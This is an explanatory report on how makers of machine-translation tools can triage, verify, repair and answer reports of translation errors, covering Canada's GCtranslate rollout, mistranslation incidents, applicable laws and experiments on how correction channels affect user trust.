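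Canada's Translation Bureau, which translates for the federal government, has a short list of questions that would work well for sorting reports. The questions, in *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes*, are whether an error could harm someone's reputation, misinform people, lead to complaints or legal action, endanger health or safety, or violate someone's language rights. The Bureau wrote them for people deciding whether to use AI for a text, and if any answer is yes, a professional should review the translation or do it from scratch. A toolmaker can ask the same questions about a translation that has already gone wrong, but should rank the answers, because a threat to someone's health is more urgent than embarrassment to a department.

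| Report | Chance of an error | Possible harm | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader says the dose in a leaflet is wrong | 53% | Poisoning | Replace the translation at once, then check |
| One person says a translated post accuses them of a crime | 53% | Arrest, loss of a job | Hide the translation at once, then check |
| Two patients say a clinic's message has the wrong day | 92% | Missed appointments | Check the same day |
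| Three diners find a menu awkward | 99% | Slight annoyance | Check at the next regular review |

In the first two rows, the maker acts before it knows whether the report is right. This is sensible when acting on a mistaken report does little harm. If the leaflet is correct, its readers have had to use the original text for a few hours, with a note that a translation is coming. If it is wrong and the maker waits, somebody may take ten times the proper dose. But people could misuse such a rule to get translations removed, so the maker should keep the original text visible and check the report quickly.

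The maker should also consider how many people will see the translation and whether they can undo actions they take because of it. An error in a template that a clinic sends every morning is more urgent than the same error in yesterday's email.

### The check, the repair and the reply

A competent speaker reads both languages and knows the subject and the readers' variety of the language. This person should see the source text, the translation and its context, but not the number of complaints, which might influence the verdict.

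Whether a reported translation is wrong often depends on context. A training presentation for *GCtranslate*, Public Services and Procurement Canada's translation tool, gives "bin" translated as *poubelle* as an example of an error. *Poubelle* means a rubbish bin, so it would be right on a kitchen sign but wrong on a warehouse shelf. A reviewer who sees only the two words cannot tell whether the translation is an error.

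Reviewers also make mistakes. La Presse Canadienne, a French-language news agency, developed a translation system called Ultrad in 2018, and people review all its English-to-French translations. Poirier and Roy studied the revised articles and concluded that human corrections were indispensable but not infallible. A second person should therefore check anything that could seriously hurt someone.

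If the translation is wrong, the maker can choose the narrowest repair that covers the wordings likely to recur, and run a regression test before releasing it. A stored phrase might fix the clinic's message within minutes, but fixing the general tendency to drop negations has to wait for the next model. The maker should keep the report open until then, or it will forget the larger fault once the urgent one is fixed.

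The reply should give the decision, the reason for it, and where and when the change takes effect. For Dr Weber's patient, it could read: "You were right. Our German translation left out the word 'not'. We corrected this message for the clinic this morning. Similar sentences may still go wrong until we release a new model, which we expect to do in March."

Users whose reports are refused should also get a reason and a way to object. For example, the reply might say, "Two German speakers checked the sentence and found it correct. *Eventuell* means 'possibly', not 'eventually'. If you meant something else, please tell us how you intended to use the text." Someone who gets this answer learns something and may well send a better report next time. Merging reports of the same sentence reduces the work, since one explanation can go to all twenty-one people who reported it.

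A repair changes only future translations, and the old message stays on the patients' phones. When an error matters, the maker should tell the clinic, and the clinic should send its patients a corrected message. The maker needs to know which customers received the faulty sentence, which is difficult if its service keeps no text. Such a maker can still publish a description of the error and ask customers to look for it.

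A public list of changes would serve people who never wrote in. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Languages | English to German |
| Fault | "Unavailable" sometimes lost its negation |
| Affected | Translations made between 3 February and 9 March |
| Repair | New model for all users on 10 March |
| Still wrong | Some sentences with two negations |
| What to do | Check messages about absences sent in this period |

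The maker should not publish names or quotations that would spread a false statement about somebody. It could publish how many reports it received for each language, how many it confirmed and how long the repairs took. Outsiders could then tell whether the reporting channel leads to repairs or only collects complaints.

### GCtranslate, the Canadian government's translation tool

Canada's federal government works in English and French, and its employees used to wait days or weeks for a translation. In Canada School of Public Service's *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026), Zepporah Toh, a director who worked on the project, explains that some grew impatient and pasted government text into free online tools without knowing where it would end up. The Translation Bureau and its parent department, Public Services and Procurement Canada, built GCtranslate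 as a safer alternative. They trained it on the Bureau's translations, and staff may use it for text up to the security level Protected B, which includes sensitive personal information.

The department launched the tool for its own staff on 10 June 2025. That September, it extended the tool to five other organisations, including the federal police and the finance ministry, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025). The rollout to the rest of the government began on 30 April 2026 and should finish in March 2027. By June 2026, the tool had translated more than 300 million words, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). Toh expects the tool to reach more than 350,000 public servants.

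The government warns users about errors and sorts texts by the harm an error could do. According to its training presentation, AI is suitable for informal emails, personal notes, Teams messages, and invitations and minutes for internal meetings. Laws, Cabinet papers, contracts, safety advisories and everything else meant for the public are listed as texts where an error could have serious consequences.

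In May 2026, the *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, from the Office of the Chief Information Officer of Canada, turned part of this advice into an instruction. Under the notice, departments should use GCtranslate by default for routine internal translation, but must have a professional translator review any high-impact text, such as one for the public or for a minister. For other texts, a review is strongly recommended but not required.

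GCtranslate users who doubt a translation can ask a translator for advice or a revision from within the tool. *Discover GCtranslate*, El-Komos's message to Parks Canada staff, gives the typical turnaround as one business day. An employee who suspects that the French version of an email has lost its "not" can have a translator confirm or correct it before sending it. Few of the tools described so far offer anything comparable.

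GCtranslate has a working correction channel for that one text, but it is less clear whether a correction improves anyone else's translations. The government has translators assess the tool's results and plans to retrain the model periodically on data selected by professionals. A translator's revision of a faulty email would be excellent training data, but neither the presentation nor the government's announcement of the rollout says whether such revisions are used, or whether the employee ever learns that the model has improved.

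Employees may also be unsure where to send a complaint. The presentation lists one address for technical issues and two managers for problems with quality or deadlines, while Parks Canada sends technical problems to its own IT desk. Someone who gets *poubelle* for a storage bin may not know whether this is a technical fault or a quality problem. They would not have to decide if a single form forwarded each report to the right people.

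The greater weakness is that the employee has to suspect an error first. The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026) reports that, according to the translators' union, the Canadian Association of Professional Employees, more than 90% of federal translations are from English into French. Many of the people who request them may read French poorly, so the colleague who receives the French text is more likely to find the mistake. For the same reason, the user satisfaction of more than 90% that the department reported from the early trial is weak evidence of accuracy.

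On 3 November 2026, about six months after the wider rollout began, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported a large number of translation errors. A large number would be expected at this scale. Even at one serious error per 10,000 words, which would be a good rate for many kinds of text, 300 million words would contain 30,000 serious errors. To judge the tool, the public would need to know how often it makes serious errors, how many of them reviewers missed, and how many the Bureau has since repaired.

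Elizabeth Marshman, who teaches translation at the University of Ottawa, had asked for careful evaluation and monitoring when the tool was still on trial. In Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants*, she said that the number of pages translated doesn't guarantee effective communication. The policy notice promises close monitoring of the tool's performance and a reassessment within two years. But departments only have to report, within 90 days of getting the tool, that they have put it into use.

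Reporting errors would take little extra work. A professional has to review every high-impact translation, so reviewers could record each serious error they correct, and the Bureau could publish the totals with a few examples.

Toh says the team had no time for all the usual approval steps, which would have delayed the tool by two or three years. This is a fair argument for launching early, because employees were already using less secure tools. But the government could have added a public record of errors at any time after the launch, so the lack of time is a weak argument against one.

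The route to a human translator also depends on having enough translators. The Bureau has more than 1,300 employees, according to Capital Current, and plans to shrink by 339 over five years as people retire or resign. The department says the final number depends on demand. If employees send fewer texts for full translation, the remaining translators may have time for more revisions. But demand could also fall because people don't notice the errors, which would make it a poor guide to how many translators the government needs.

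### People who never used the tool

Antoine Hersberger, the union's vice-president, gave Capital Current a hypothetical example. Someone who reads an inaccurate French explanation of a tax credit on a government page may conclude that they don't qualify and never claim the money. The government's rules call for a professional to review such a page. But if an error got through, the reader couldn't reach a translator through GCtranslate, because only government staff can do that, and might never learn that there was anything to report.

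In July 2025, Siddaramaiah, then chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted on Facebook in Kannada that he had paid his last respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi. Facebook automatically translated the post into English as a statement that he himself had "passed away". His media adviser wrote to Meta, Facebook's owner, and asked it to suspend automatic translation from Kannada until the translations were more reliable. Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem.

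The complaint worked within days, but few people have a media adviser or can count on newspapers to report their objections. The Palestinian man whose "good morning" became "attack them" in Hebrew in 2017 had no such help. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read his post before the police arrested him. Facebook apologised only afterwards.

Neither man had asked for a translation, and neither would normally have seen it, since Facebook shows people their own posts in the original language. A platform could do several things for people in this position:

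- Let authors see how their posts appear in other languages, and turn off the translation of a post with one click.
- Put a report link beside every automatic translation, and let people use it without an account.
- Hold back translations that contain a death, a threat or an accusation until a second system or a person has compared them with the original.
- Label the text as a machine translation and keep the original next to it.

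The last measure might have helped most in the Palestinian case, if it had led the police to ask an Arabic speaker to read the post. Holding back translations can keep readers from understanding many accurate and urgent posts about deaths and threats. A platform could hold them back only for languages it often mistranslates.

Organisations that publish machine translations should expect such complaints to reach their lawyers. In BetaKit's *As Google and Cohere expand multilingual AI offerings*, the law professor Argyri Panezi advises companies to be prepared for legal responsibility for any AI-generated content they use.

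### What the law requires

Laws on data protection, AI, online platforms and health care are all relevant to wrong translations, but most require a procedure rather than a better translation.

| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires | Correction or process |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Correcting or erasing inaccurate data about a person | Correction |
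| EU AI Act | Makers and professional users of high-risk systems | Monitoring, and reports of serious incidents | Mainly process |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms, except small ones | A way to challenge decisions about users' content | Process, with reversal of wrong decisions |
| US health care rule | Health programmes with federal funding | Human review of critical machine translations | Process |

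The GDPR, in force since May 2018, comes closest to a right to a correction. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay, and the person the data is about can demand a correction. The organisation normally has one month to respond. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and explain how to complain to a regulator. A translation that says a named man has died is information about him, so he should be able to demand a correction. The patient who found Dr Weber's door locked could not demand one, because the wrong statement was about Dr Weber.

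It is less clear what an AI company has to correct when the error comes from the model's weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that whether a model itself contains personal data must be judged case by case.

The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has tried to settle the question with two complaints against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. The Austrian regulator passed the case to its Irish counterpart, which was still working on it in March 2025.

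That month noyb filed the second complaint, in Norway, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had produced a false story that he had murdered two of his children, mixed with true details such as his home town. By then OpenAI had released a version that searched the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story. noyb considered this insufficient because the false information might still be in the model. Both complaints were undecided in the spring of 2025, so a maker would be unwise to assume that filtering the output satisfies the law.

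The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform after sale, and to report serious incidents to the authorities. Organisations that use such a system have to monitor it and tell the maker about risks. If the maker finds that a system no longer meets the Act's requirements, it has to fix, disable or withdraw it, but a single wrong sentence would rarely show that a system fails to meet them.

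Most translation tools are not high-risk systems. The Act's list covers uses such as asylum decisions and access to public benefits, and its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work that can fall outside the strict rules. Under the original text, most high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Makers can find the date that applies to their product in the consolidated text of the Act.

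The Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms of all sizes since February 2024, though small companies are exempt from its complaint rules. Suppose a platform's software mistranslates "good morning" as a threat and removes the post. The author has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform may not leave the decision to software alone, and it must restore the post if the complaint is justified. If the platform instead leaves the post online with a false translation beside it, the author has no removal to challenge. The author could report the translation as illegal content, for example as defamation, but that procedure is meant for material supplied by users, and the platform produced the translation.

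**The US health care rule**, which took effect in July 2024, implements the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination. A hospital that receives federal funding must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains technical or figurative language. A consent form or a list of doses would clearly need review.

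The hospital must meet this duty before the patient sees the text. The rule doesn't require the hospital to send the translator's corrections to the tool's maker, or the maker to use them, so a translator at another hospital may have to correct the same sentence again.

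## Testing what correction does to users' trust

A correction channel could increase users' trust in a translation tool, because they can do something about the mistakes they find, or it could reduce their trust, because correcting mistakes draws attention to them. Researchers have found evidence for both effects, though not in experiments on translation.

### Forecasts that people could adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well American high-school students had done on a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned more money for more accurate predictions.

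The first study took place in a laboratory with 288 people. Among those who had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged for all 20 students and using only their own, 32% chose the model. That share was 76% among people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

A second study, with 816 people online, tested how much control was enough.

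| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

In the third study, 818 people used an assigned method for ten forecasts, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied and more willing to use it unchanged in the second round (30%, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust it). However, those who had been unable to adjust it had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they hadn't learned how inaccurate their own would be.

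The adjustments themselves did little good. In the second round, people who adjusted the model without limit were off by 20.25 percentiles on average, compared with 18.20 for people who left it alone and 24.50 for those who ignored it. Control helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning a model that was more accurate than they were. Bilingual users of a translation tool, by contrast, can often see that a "not" is missing and put it back.

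### Errors that people had to correct

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found the opposite effect. In their online study, 153 people viewed 90 pictures in three rounds of 30. An AI system had supposedly drawn boxes around the human faces, but the researchers had prepared the boxes, with mistakes in 18 pictures.

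Some participants only said whether each picture was right or wrong, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers. The others also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated, but the corrections had no effect. Depending on the version a participant saw, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%.

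Afterwards, participants rated three statements, such as "The system performs reliably". People who had corrected boxes trusted the system less (F(1,147) = 7.61, p < 0.01) and thought it was less accurate (F(1,147) = 6.99, p < 0.01). F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and p is the probability of a result at least this large if correcting made no difference. The effect on trust was fairly small, accounting for about 5% of the variation.

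Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to trust the system more if it seemed to improve in response to their corrections. Participants noticed whether it was improving, but this had no significant effect on their trust. The researchers suggest that people remember mistakes better when they have spent time fixing them.

These results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the studies measured different things. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that research on people and machines distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people chose to use the model, while Honeycutt and colleagues asked what people thought of it. Someone may consider a tool unreliable and still use it because they can fix its output. The corrections also differed in scope. The forecasters could improve the forecast that determined their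 pay, while people who corrected boxes could only hope for better boxes in the next round, on pictures they had no use for.

### Three more experiments, and a discrepancy

In the 2020 experiment, the people who corrected boxes were the only ones who thought the system was learning. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the effect of correcting from the effect of this belief by adding the two missing combinations: people who corrected boxes without expecting the system to learn, and people who only said whether the system was right or wrong but believed it was learning. All 107 participants saw three rounds of 30 pictures, and the system's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

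| Measure | Effect of correcting boxes | Effect of believing the system was updating |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Not significant | Not significant |
| Estimated accuracy | Not significant (F(1,103) = 3.71) | Not significant (F(1,103) = 0.17) |
| Perceived change over the three rounds | More negative (F(1,103) = 3.95, p < 0.05) | Not significant |

The 2026 paper's abstract reports that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy where there was an objectively correct answer. That was true in 2020, but the paper's results section does not show it for the enlarged experiment.

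The results aren't strong evidence against the earlier finding either. With this many participants, F has to reach about 3.93 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so estimated accuracy just missed the threshold and perceived change just passed it. The two results are too close to treat one as a discovery and the other as nothing. If the effect on trust is as large as it was in 2020, an experiment with 107 people has only about a 64% chance of detecting it. The experiment was also not a fully independent retest, because two of its four groups were participants from 2020.

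The finding about updates is also uncertain, because people who were supposed to believe the system was learning gave an average of only 4.71 out of 7 when asked whether it used their feedback correctly.

In Experiments 2 and 3, a simple program guessed whether a text passage came from a history or a computer science textbook, and listed the five words that had influenced its guess most. Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages, and the program was right 80% of the time. One group reviewed the guesses for quality control, with no suggestion that the program would learn from their reviews. A second group corrected the topic and rated the list of words, and a third also rewrote the list. Both of these groups believed the program was learning, although it wasn't.

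Neither type of correction significantly affected trust among 144 people online (p = 0.43) or 94 university students (p = 0.23). Correction didn't significantly affect their estimates of accuracy either. People in all groups thought the program was getting better, whereas people in the face experiment had thought the system was getting worse. Accuracy never changed in either case. Experiment 3 varied the order of the passages, so an easy final round can't explain the apparent improvement.

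### Does it matter whether an error is objective?

Honeycutt and colleagues think the kind of correction explains the difference. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting a box means fixing an obvious mistake. Which five words best identify a history textbook is partly a matter of opinion, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the program to follow the user's judgment.

Honeycutt and colleagues' own data give a reason for doubt. The errors that people in the second text group corrected were also objective, since a passage about the French Revolution doesn't come from a computer science textbook, yet these people didn't trust the program significantly less than people who gave no feedback. The face and text experiments also differed in other ways; for example, only the text program gave reasons for its answers. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they did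 not vary subjectivity within a single experiment.

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) provides stronger evidence against the explanation. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a program had sorted into hockey and baseball, a task about as objective as finding faces. The program sorted 15 of them correctly. Some people could send it the correct topic, and others could tell it which words to look for. Smith-Renner and colleagues told them that the program would use this feedback after the last email, but it never did. People who gave either kind of feedback trusted the program more than people who gave none (F(2,172) = 4.27, p = 0.015).

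Some participants also saw which three words had influenced the program most. These explanations made people more frustrated, largely because the words were often poor clues. The table shows how many of the 178 participants expected to be frustrated if they used the program for real work.

| | No feedback | Corrected the topic | Suggested words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
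| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

People were most frustrated when they got an explanation but had no way to respond. But the interaction was not significant, so the evidence doesn't show that explanations were especially annoying to people who couldn't respond. The separate effects of getting an explanation and being unable to respond may have added up. The results suggest that a warning in a translation tool, such as "This sentence may be wrong", would frustrate people less if they could also do something about it.

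Smith-Renner and colleagues' results suggest another way to reconcile the studies. People who suggested words trusted the program more than people who gave no feedback, but thought it was less accurate. Detailed correction may therefore make people think less of a system's past work but expect it to improve. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the program to sort their boss's emails, which invites them to think about the improved version. Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system performs reliably, which mostly concerns what people have just seen.

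The benefit may also disappear when a system is already accurate. In a second study, with 180 people, the program was right about 18 of the 20 emails. Suggesting words without seeing an explanation lowered trust, compared with having neither feedback nor explanations. Many translation tools are closer in accuracy to this program than to the weak one, at least for widely spoken languages, so asking their users for detailed corrections could reduce trust.

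Corrections to a translation can be objective or subjective. Two fluent speakers would agree that *Ich werde morgen verfügbar sein* is missing the "not" from the original, but they might disagree about whether a message should be more formal. A single edit often includes both kinds of correction.

These experiments also don't cover people who can't read the translation. Honeycutt and colleagues excluded anyone who recognised fewer than 75% of either the errors or the correct answers. Their results may apply to bilingual users, but they provide little evidence about English speakers who send messages in German they can't read.

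### Buttons that do nothing, and advice that nobody takes

In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves. If the same happens with translation, a user whose correction disappears may think they filled in the form wrongly.

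Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), including Vaccaro, tested the effect on satisfaction again in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* and found it was much smaller. They had 762 American adults look at a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had one that only shuffled them. Offering a slider raised satisfaction by an estimated 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 1 point in the earlier study. Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users also found a small effect.

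Only 28% of the people given the dummy slider used it, and using it raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. A maker who adds a dummy control to please users would therefore deceive them for very little gain.

People may also resent being ignored. Honeycutt and colleagues' 2020 paper describes research from the 1990s on how groups make decisions, in which participants trusted a team leader more if the leader considered their input and less if the leader ignored it. The 2026 paper cites a study of computer systems in which people were more frustrated when they saw no meaningful result from their feedback than when they had no way to give any.

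If this is also true of translation tools, a channel with no visible effect could be worse than no channel. The 2020 face experiment offers some evidence against this, since people whose corrections seemed to work trusted the system no more than people whose corrections seemed to fail. But they spent about 14 minutes on pictures that meant nothing to them, and the result may not hold for someone who has reported the same mistranslation of their own name three times.

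Users may expect a tool to improve even if they have no way to correct it. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' first study, 53% of the people who gave no feedback thought the program would correctly sort an email it had previously got wrong. Some thought such programs learn from experience. Users of a translation tool might likewise assume that an old error no longer occurs, and stop checking for it.

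### What studies of language models add

Lower trust can be good, because some people trust a tool more than it deserves. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its accuracy justifies. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to calibrate their trust from experience. Participants answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the earlier conversations, the model argued for the right answer with some participants and always argued for the wrong one with others.

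When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. When they did not see it, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they had not learned which model to trust.

A translation user who can't read German is in much the same position as the people who never saw the answers. A reply such as "You were right, the 'not' was missing" would give this user information they wouldn't get from ordinary use of the tool. Seeing the results of their reports could therefore help users calibrate their trust, even if it makes them more suspicious, but nobody appears to have tested this.

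Being able to edit the output might have the opposite effect. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote with AI suggestions that they could easily change. They felt in control of their text, which the researchers think may have hidden how much the AI influenced their choice of ideas. Similarly, someone who can edit a translation might feel that they have checked it when they have only changed a greeting.

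In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025), experts who steered a prediction model by hand obtained a more accurate model than experts who used an automated method. Trust rose slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.896). This shows that people can improve a system without trusting it noticeably more than others do, but it doesn't prove that control has no effect on trust.

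A single trust score can also hide differences in how much people rely on correct and incorrect answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. When the model gave sources, people relied less on its incorrect answers. A test of correction channels should measure reliance on correct and incorrect output separately.

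### A test plan for a translation tool

The maker of a translation tool could run the following experiment before adding a channel. It would randomly assign people to six groups.

| Group | What people can do about an error | What they see afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | Nothing | Nothing |
| Information only | Nothing | A list of errors and their corrections |
| Report | Mark a translation as wrong | "Thank you" |
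| Report with result | Mark a translation as wrong | The same list, with the errors they reported marked |
| Edit | Suggest a replacement | "Thank you" |
| Edit with result | Suggest a replacement | The same list, with the errors they corrected marked |

The information-only group is needed because a visible result both shows people that their feedback mattered and tells them which translations were wrong. If this group becomes just as good at catching errors as the two groups that see results, the maker could get the same benefit by publishing a list of known errors.

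1. **Recruit bilingual people and people who know only the original language, and analyse them separately.** People who can't read the translation should get a translation back into their own language, whichever group they are in. In the edit groups, they can restate what they meant.

2. **Let people practise with the channel.** Everyone sees the same 40 translations, 32 right and 8 wrong. The wrong ones should include both reversed meanings and clumsy phrasing. Feedback should be optional, as it is in most products.

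3. **Really use the feedback.** Bilingual reviewers check what people submit, and the maker stores the approved corrections as fixed phrases. The researchers then don't have to deceive anyone, because "Thank you" and the list of corrections are both honest.

4. **Test everyone on 40 new translations, again with 8 wrong.** They should come from the same unchanged model, and the stored phrases must not affect them. Otherwise, people may trust the tool more simply because it has improved. For each translation, people choose between sending it and having a bilingual person check it, with a small bonus for good decisions.

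5. **Ask about trust last.** People should also estimate how many of 100 translations are right, and say whether they think the tool learns from its users. Asking earlier could make them more careful during the test.

6. **Compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who never used the channel.** Those who choose to send corrections may have been more suspicious from the start.

The maker should hide the channel during this test, so that the results show what people have learned about the tool. In a second round, the maker could restore it to see whether people use a translation more readily when they can edit it, as Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasters did.

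The main results are how many correct and incorrect translations people send without checking them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) is based on the hypothesis that people with high trust accept more wrong recommendations, while people with low trust reject more right ones. If so, any change in trust would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. The following results are invented, and the totals are based on 900 of every 1,000 translations being correct.

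| | No channel | Report without result | Edit with result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1–7) | 5.6 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Right translations sent unchecked | 95% (855) | 70% (630) | 90% (810) |
| Wrong translations sent unchecked | 80% (80) | 60% (60) | 40% (40) |
| All translations sent unchecked | 935 | 690 | 850 |
| Translations checked | 65 | 310 | 150 |

Judged by trust alone, both channels seem to fail. The overall share of translations that people rely on is also misleading. People without a channel send 80 of the 100 wrong translations unchecked, but they seem well calibrated because they send 93.5% of all translations unchecked, which is close to the 90% that are right.

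People who could edit and see the result trust the tool less than people without a channel, but they are much better at telling correct translations from wrong ones. They send half as many errors as people without a channel and have 85 more translations checked. People who could only report, and never saw a result, are mostly just more suspicious. They have nearly five times as many translations checked as people without a channel, and still send 60 of the 100 errors.

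Whether the extra checks are worthwhile depends on how bad an undetected error is compared with the effort of a check. The edit channel prevents 40 errors but adds 85 checks, so it is worthwhile if an undetected error is more than about twice as bad as an extra check (85 / 40 = 2.1). That is almost certainly true of a medical letter, but probably not of a menu. The report channel without a visible result prevents 20 errors but adds 245 checks, so an error would have to be more than 12 times as bad as an extra check.

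The experiment needs a fairly large number of people. Suppose the maker wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in how often people send wrong translations. If every decision were independent, each group would need about 385 decisions about wrong translations. But one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each person sees eight wrong translations and the correlation between their decisions is 0.2, the maker needs 2.4 times as many decisions (1 + 7 × 0.2). That comes to about 115 people per group, or roughly 700 in all. The maker would need twice as many people to study bilingual and monolingual users separately, and about four times as many to detect a fall of only 5 percentage points. The 2026 face experiment had about 27 people per group.

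After the experiment, the maker could try the most promising channel on a random sample of real accounts. It should apply corrections only to the accounts that made them, so that the comparison group doesn't benefit too. Usage logs can't show whether people had a colleague check a translation, so the maker would need to ask some users, with their permission, what they did with particular translations. It would also need bilingual reviewers to judge whether those translations were right.
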